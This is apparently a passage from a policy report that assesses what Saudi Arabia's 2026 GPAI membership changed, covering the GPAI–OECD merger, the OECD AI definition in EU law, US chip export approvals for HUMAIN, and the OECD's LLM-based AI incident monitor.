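The disagreement over GPAI's mission probably did the most damage. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that elsewhere, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying out policy. According to Brookings, the confusion frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents.

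A Brookings commentary calls GPAI's growth from 15 founding members to 29 its most demonstrable success. A sceptic would reply that this growth shows that governments wanted to join, not that they acted differently afterwards. The commentary also consistently favours the OECD, and it doesn't examine whether any GPAI report influenced a country's laws or programmes. It is good evidence that GPAI worked badly, but it can't show that GPAI had no effect on policy.

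### What the merger changed

On paper, the merger dealt with all three problems. The OECD's core budget now gives the secretariat steadier funding, and all members, not just Canada and France, oversee the experts' work. GPAI's experts joined the OECD's network, and the OECD's working party on AI governance became part of the new structure. Brookings expected the combination to be "much stronger than the two individual parts" and to let GPAI's work feed directly into the OECD's recommendations.

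That forecast dates from two months after the merger, and no later independent assessment seems to have tested it. GPAI gained a more secure budget and a clearer division of labour, but no new powers over its members. The sceptic's complaint about weak obligations therefore applies just as much to the partnership Saudi Arabia joined in 2026.

### How a non-binding definition became law

The best reply to this view is that non-binding texts can end up in law. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest example.

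The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. The Act adopted in 2024 dropped the list and used wording very close to the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations.

| Element | OECD definition, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3 |
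|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A machine-based system | The same |
| Purpose | Explicit or implicit objectives | The same |
| Method | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
| Outputs | Such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The same |
| Effect | Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | The same |
| Autonomy | Systems vary in how autonomous they are | The system must be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" |
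| Adaptiveness after deployment | Systems vary in how adaptive they are | The system "may" be adaptive |

The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, noting only that AI systems differ in both. The EU moved both into the definition in its AI Act. A system needs some autonomy to count as AI under the Act, but adaptiveness is optional. The preamble explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement. It also excludes systems that only apply rules people wrote, which the OECD's definition does not.

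Suppose a bank uses a program that rejects every loan application from people below a fixed income. An employee wrote the rule and the program only applies it, so the program probably falls outside the EU's AI Act. If the bank switches to a system that infers from past loans who is likely to repay, the new system meets both the Act's and the OECD's definitions of an AI system. The OECD's definition has no legal consequences for the bank. Under the Act, however, assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, subject to duties on risk management, data and human oversight. For uses that the Act bans outright, fines can reach EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

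Like the EU, the Council of Europe borrowed the OECD's definition. Its 2024 convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, uses nearly the same words.

European legislators' use of the OECD's definition is strong evidence of the OECD's influence but weaker evidence of GPAI's, because the OECD revised the definition eight months before the merger. The legislators could have written their own definition, but chose the OECD's because they wanted their rules to fit with other countries' rules. Saudi Arabia has gained a place in the discussions where future OECD texts may begin, which is useful if its officials bring good proposals.

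If the government adopts its draft Responsible AI Policy, it could use OECD wording, such as this definition, and give it legal force in Saudi Arabia. But it could do so as an adherent to the OECD Recommendation, without being a GPAI member. A Saudi company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with the EU AI Act whether or not Saudi Arabia belongs to GPAI.

### The American chip approvals

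Saudi Arabia's plans for AI depend on advanced chips, most of which come from American companies that need their government's permission to export them. A sceptic can point out that these export decisions have much larger and more immediate effects than anything GPAI does.

Saudi Arabia and the United States signed two AI agreements when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025. The first was a memorandum of understanding that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), would give the kingdom access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed the second on 19 November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*). According to the *Joint Statement* (2025), this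 partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and applications, national skills and investment. The Arab Gulf States Institute thought the visit had jump-started cooperation on AI, after a period in which few clear details were public.

The US government approved chip exports on the same day as the second agreement, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. It allowed HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave the same allowance to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, but did not describe the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes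 Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) raised the idea of publicising them as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf, which suggests that they were still not public.

The United States tightened its general rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from evading export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the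 US government's measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, also restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries. Saudi Arabia has long been in one of these groups, which the United States monitors because of missile technology, so HUMAIN's purchases probably still need licences. HUMAIN wants to sell computing power to foreign customers, and the rule limits how much it can sell to Chinese ones. GPAI's publications cannot restrict HUMAIN's choice of customers in this way.

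### HUMAIN and its money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. The company builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops AI models and products, including Allam, an Arabic model. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and xAI among its partners.

HUMAIN's announcements are large, but many are still plans. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports most of the figures below.

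| Item | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| US export approval, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalent chips | Approved, with conditions |
| Purchases from Nvidia, announced November 2025 | 600,000 chips | Plan |
| Data centre with xAI, announced November 2025 | 500 MW | Plan |
| Expansion with Nvidia, announced October 2026 | About 27,000 chips, up to 84 MW | To start in late 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027 |
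| HUMAIN's total data centre capacity by 2030 | 3 GW (3,000 MW) | Target |

The US approval of November 2025 covers only about 6% of the 600,000 chips that HUMAIN said it wanted. The expansion announced in October 2026 would provide less than 3% of the capacity planned for 2030. HUMAIN will therefore need many more chips, and continued American goodwill, to meet its target.

Some of HUMAIN's capacity is for foreign companies. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW are for an American customer that HUMAIN did not name. In another deal, HUMAIN agreed to set aside at least 50 MW for Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*.

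Much of HUMAIN's known funding comes from the Saudi state. In November 2026 the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN, and the PIF kept 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. A week later, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) reported new financing from Infra, the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. HUMAIN is also preparing to sell shares to the public, but has not announced the offering's timetable or size.

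The evidence on foreign investment is less clear. *Saudi Arabia ranks among world's top 10 for private AI investment* (Arab News, August 2026) cited a World Bank report for the ranking. Private investment can be domestic, however, so the ranking does not show how much money came from abroad. The largest figure in the agreements with Washington is the almost $1 trillion that Saudi Arabia promised to invest in the United States, up from the $600 billion it had promised in May 2025.

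HUMAIN also depends on events outside its and the Saudi government's control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to focus more on compliance and on checking how customers use its chips. Members of the US Congress were pushing to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Any of these could affect Saudi AI more in a year than GPAI's whole work programme.

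### Did GPAI membership play any part?

No public evidence shows that joining GPAI has changed Saudi Arabia's AI partnerships. The American approval and both AI agreements came three months before Saudi Arabia joined, so membership cannot have been a reason for them. The Commerce Department's statement, the White House's fact sheet and the joint statement do not mention GPAI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the HUMAIN and G42 deals rest on agreements between governments, which is consistent with this timing. Saudi cooperation with France began even earlier. Arab News' *Saudi-French AI ties deepen as Kingdom scales up digital economy* (2026) traces the two countries' work on generative AI to an investment forum in Paris in June 2023.

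The deals that followed the accession could in principle have benefited from it, but no public account of them seems to credit GPAI.

The UAE, a more useful comparison, is not on the OECD's list of GPAI members, but in July 2026 the United States moved it into a favoured group for export controls and gave its government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) attributes the decision to military cooperation against Iran, trade, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia and Israel both belong to GPAI, but neither is in the favoured group, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia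 AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

The November 2026 rule also supports this view. The United States added licence requirements for chips going to five more countries because it feared the chips would end up in China. Two of the five, Brazil and Singapore, are GPAI members. GPAI membership is evidently neither necessary for easy access to American chips nor enough to secure it. These cases cannot rule out a small effect on how companies or officials view Saudi Arabia, but anyone who claims one still has to produce evidence.

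If GPAI membership and the chip deals are linked, the deals may have helped Saudi Arabia join, rather than the reverse. The United States had just signed an AI partnership with the kingdom, so it had little reason to veto the Saudi application. No document confirms that the partnership influenced the US position in GPAI.

The sceptic is therefore right about chips and money. But the published purpose of the American conditions is to protect US technology, above all from China, and the public statements include no condition on how Saudi ministries use AI on the kingdom's own residents. The unpublished requirements might include one. The OECD AI Principles do cover that subject, but they lack the force of an export licence, which an American official can refuse.

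## What Saudi Arabia has done as a member, and the Arabic incident monitor

The most concrete promise in Al-Ghamdi's New Delhi speech, as reported in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Becomes First Arab Member of Global AI Partnership* (2026), was to expand AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. SDAIA and the OECD had already agreed on this work in September 2024, and the OECD's AI incident database probably included Arabic news reports by November 2025, three months before Saudi Arabia joined GPAI. The kingdom has since attended a Plenary in Paris as a member, but there is no public evidence that membership has added anything to the monitoring.

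### How the monitor works

The database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). An OECD expert group started it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, to give policymakers evidence about the harm that AI does. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* distinguishes two kinds of entry. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. In an AI hazard, it could plausibly do so but has not yet. Four kinds of harm count:

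- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

It is an incident if a self-driving car hits a cyclist, and a hazard if testers find that the car sometimes ignores red lights.

All the entries come from news reports, and software does most of the work:

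1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes only events with AI-related tags, such as facial recognition.
2. A small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, using a summary of each. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
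3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, this time from their content. The event takes the most common label among its articles, so an "incident" with three articles becomes a hazard if two of them describe a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the system picks according to each outlet's ranking in its own country.
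5. The system finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The system runs daily on events that are one to four days old. Reports that appear later are likely to become separate entries. The OECD has used this method since November 2024 and is reprocessing older entries to match.

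The OECD's description puts the output at around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The higher figure looks right, because the OECD's *AIM* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards shortly before mid-November 2026 and about 19,438 in late November.

That total counts more than harms. The late November entries in the OECD's *AIM* list a bank's forecast of job losses and a warning by the Pope about military AI as hazards. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it warns that entries do not represent its official views. The summaries can also be wrong. Two entries from November 2026 about South Korea, one on data breaches and one on cheating in exams, give 2023 as the year of the events, which is probably the model's mistake.

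### A robot in Riyadh

In March 2024, a humanoid robot named Muhammad appeared to grope a female reporter during a live demonstration at DeepFest, a technology event in Riyadh. The OECD's *Saudi Humanoid Robot Accused of Inappropriate Behavior at Launch Event* (2024) classifies this as an incident involving psychological, reputational and human rights harm.

Reports differed on whether the robot acted by itself or followed a script, and its developers said it had behaved as expected. The model still classified most of the articles as incidents, so the entry was labelled an incident under the majority rule. It classified reports by Mashable India and the Siasat Daily as hazards because they confirmed no actual harm. The entry also contains an article about checking that robots don't break people's dishes, which is unrelated to the Riyadh case.

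One could reasonably side with the minority, since a startled reporter fits the OECD's four kinds of harm only loosely. Another odd entry from the region, the OECD's *Conflict in Middle East Disrupts AI Data Centers and Infrastructure* (2026), covers attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, including Amazon's. The attacks did physical damage, but the entry is classed as a hazard because no AI system caused the harm. On a strict reading it should not be listed at all, because the danger came from the attackers rather than from the development or use of AI. It would therefore be unwise to compare countries by their number of incidents.

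The robot incident was added to AIM without Arabic sources. A video of the robot misbehaving in public spread, and outlets in India, Britain, the United States and Greece wrote about it. This was six months before SDAIA and the OECD signed their agreement.

### The 2024 memorandum and what now exists

SDAIA and the OECD signed a memorandum of understanding on 10 September 2024, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2024). SDAIA (2024) said in its press release that the agreement would use AIM "to track data in the Arabic language". The two would also work with local bodies to make incident reporting more complete, and add material from the Middle East to the OECD's policy database. SDAIA gave the fair reason that little information about AI incidents in the region was available. The release gives no deadline or target number of entries.

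According to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*, a report on the kingdom's adherence in 2025, Saudi Arabia and the OECD had launched an Arabic-language "MENA Observatory on Responsible AI" (MENA stands for the Middle East and North Africa). No public account seems to explain whether this observatory is more than the Arabic part of the OECD's existing databases.

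AIM now includes Arabic sources. The best evidence is an entry about Amira Hassan, an Egyptian media personality known as Amira El Dahab, who complained to the authorities in November 2025 about a fake video of herself. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Egyptian Public Figure* (2025), as the entry is titled, lists 24 articles about the case, all in Arabic. They come from outlets in several countries, including Egypt, Yemen and Iraq, and two are from the Saudi outlets Okaz and Sada.

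The starting date is harder to establish, but Arabic coverage probably began between late 2024 and November 2025. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, says that software scored the tone of articles with VADER, a word list made for English. This suggests that the older system dealt mainly with English articles. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Egyptian Artists Spark Legal Action* (2023) is dated a year before the memorandum, but that doesn't show when Arabic coverage began, because the OECD may have added Arabic material while reprocessing its older entries. The El Dahab entry is better evidence because it falls under the current method, which normally collects articles within four days.

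The OECD publishes a total for the whole database but no count by language, so outsiders can't tell how many entries draw on Arabic reports.

Other entries from the region are similar to El Dahab's. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Target Lebanese Singer Haifa Wehbe* (2025) describes fake images and videos that led to legal action in Egypt. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Used in Extortion Attempt Against Arab Artist* (2026) reports that someone demanded $50,000 from the Iraqi-Tunisian artist Zahraa Ben Mime to withhold an explicit video fabricated with AI. AIM's English summaries bring these serious harms to the attention of officials who don't read Arabic. This is a benefit of the memorandum, but it does not depend on Saudi membership of GPAI.

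### What the press can't report

The OECD accepts that its entries probably represent only part of the harm AI does. An editor of the separate AI Incident Database told TIME that all reporting worldwide was a fraction of what people experience. Journalists' interests also shift. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorted AIM's reports into 14 themes and found that some received a growing share of coverage while others faded. A theme can fade because the harm has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

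The place of publication may matter too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in the Global North and South because differences in coverage could affect regulators who rely on the news. It used only English-language articles, so it can't show how the Arabic press compares.

Saudi courts have imprisoned people for online posts and the state has executed a journalist, so the gaps there are probably largest where the government is involved. A celebrity deepfake is a fairly safe story for the region's press because the culprit is usually a private criminal and the authorities can appear as rescuers. One of the 24 articles on El Dahab, in the Egyptian newspaper Dostor, reported that she praised the interior ministry for acting quickly.

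Suppose instead that Saudi police detain a man because a camera system misidentified him. Before the case can reach AIM, he or his family must risk talking to a journalist, and an outlet must risk publishing the story. The article also has to mention AI, or Event Registry may not tag it. Foreign outlets and exiled Saudis could report the case more freely but would have more trouble confirming it.

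Even then, the majority rule could distort the result. If three foreign outlets report a wrongful arrest and eight local ones carry an official statement that the system poses a risk but has harmed nobody, AIM would probably record a hazard. The rule protects against one careless article, but it works only if outlets write independently. Saudi outlets often repeat the same Saudi Press Agency text, as they did when reporting the accession.

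The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. Supervisory decisions would help little with the Saudi state's own systems, because the kingdom's data protection supervisor, SDAIA, develops some of them. Direct submissions are more promising, provided that people can make them safely. Until then, a lack of Saudi entries about the police or the ministries would be very weak evidence that their systems do no harm.

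### The Plenary in Paris

Saudi Arabia first took part as a member at GPAI's fifth Plenary, which met at the OECD's headquarters from 9 to 11 June 2026. SDAIA sent Rehab Alarfaj, its general manager of strategic partnerships and indices. According to a Saudi Press Agency report in Asharq Al-Awsat, she joined discussions on AI governance, putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, and GPAI's future direction.

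Alarfaj called for practical tools for applying the principles. She wanted the tools to allow for differences in countries' priorities and in how developed their institutions are, while keeping the principles consistent worldwide.

Most members could probably agree with this, since a small country with one AI official needs different guidance from France. But "national priorities" could also cover a government's wish to exempt its security services, and it isn't clear from the published account which priorities Alarfaj would exclude. The proposal was not new to GPAI. Its ministers had backed an AI Policy Toolkit for economies worldwide in February, and by late November the OECD's website offered a toolkit for mapping a country's policies and finding examples from elsewhere. No public record connects Saudi Arabia with its design.

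The kingdom's interest in influencing GPAI also predates its membership. Before GPAI's 2025 ministerial meeting, Al-Ghamdi said in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* that Saudi Arabia was ready to help shape GPAI's future.

There is no public sign yet of Saudi experts in GPAI's working groups or of a Saudi seat on the Steering Group. On the normal timetable the kingdom could not have a seat before 2027, so its absence means little. Members can nominate experts at any time, so the lack of named experts is slightly stronger evidence of limited participation. But nine months is a short time to judge a new member, and SDAIA may have nominated people without announcing it.

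### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Saudi companies could take part in GPAI's work through the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. The OECD developed the framework at the G7's request so that organisations could describe publicly how they follow the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that it covers the code's 11 actions under seven themes, including how an organisation evaluates risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content.

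The framework opened in February 2025, and the OECD published 25 reports that year. A simpler version followed in late May 2026, partly to attract smaller companies. It combines tick-box answers with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and then see what each one does. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September.

No Saudi company appears to have announced a report. HUMAIN, the obvious candidate, could describe how it tests its Allam model before release, who can halt a deployment, and what it does when a customer misuses the model. Readers would have to take much of this on trust, but they could compare HUMAIN's answers with those of other developers and hold the company to them later.

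HUMAIN would not need the kingdom's GPAI membership to submit a report, because the framework is open to organisations that develop advanced AI. A report would therefore be better evidence of HUMAIN's openness than of the accession's effect. The company still has time to submit one for the OECD's next analysis, which will use reports received by 15 January 2027.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published a technical paper on its new OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026, the day before GPAI's ministers welcomed Saudi Arabia. The Index measures countries' AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the OECD AI Recommendation. It combines many indicators, including some that already existed in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and others that the OECD developed for the Index.

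The Index is closer to an assessment than the count of policies that SDAIA has publicised as a third-place ranking. The OECD's public summary doesn't make clear whether the Index covers Saudi Arabia. If it does, the individual indicators would be more useful than the overall rank, because a country can score well on computing power and skills but badly on the rights that the Recommendation's second principle protects, and a combined score could hide this. It would also be worth checking whether the number of policies a government reports counts towards its score.

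SDAIA evidently takes such measures seriously, as it has a general manager for indices and sent her to Paris.

### Work that began before the accession

Saudi Arabia was already active in international AI policy when it joined GPAI, so its later activity is not necessarily a result of membership.

| Activity | Date | Connection with membership |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on Arabic-language monitoring | September 2024 | Began 17 months before accession |
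| Arabic articles in AIM | Probably by November 2025 | In place before accession |
| Contributions to the International AI Safety Report | 2025 and 2026 editions | Began before accession, separate from GPAI |
| Updated deepfake guidelines | May 2026 | After accession, no stated link |
| Plenary in Paris | June 2026 | Attended as a member |
| Statement for the Arab Group at the UN | June 2026 | After accession, outside GPAI |

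The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. SDAIA helped prepare the report for the second year running, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The new deepfake guidelines update guidance from May 2025, nine months before the accession, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes*. SDAIA would probably have revised that guidance anyway, though it could have used AIM to decide which abuses to tackle first. The guidelines fit the monitor's regional entries well, since so many of those concern fake videos. They treat deepfakes as a technology with good and bad uses, whose effects depend on intent, context and oversight.

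Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges responsible AI governance at UN* (2026) reported on 20 June that Saudi Arabia had delivered a statement on behalf of the Arab Group at a UN General Assembly dialogue in New York with the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The statement called for closer international cooperation on the responsible use of AI and on its benefits for development.
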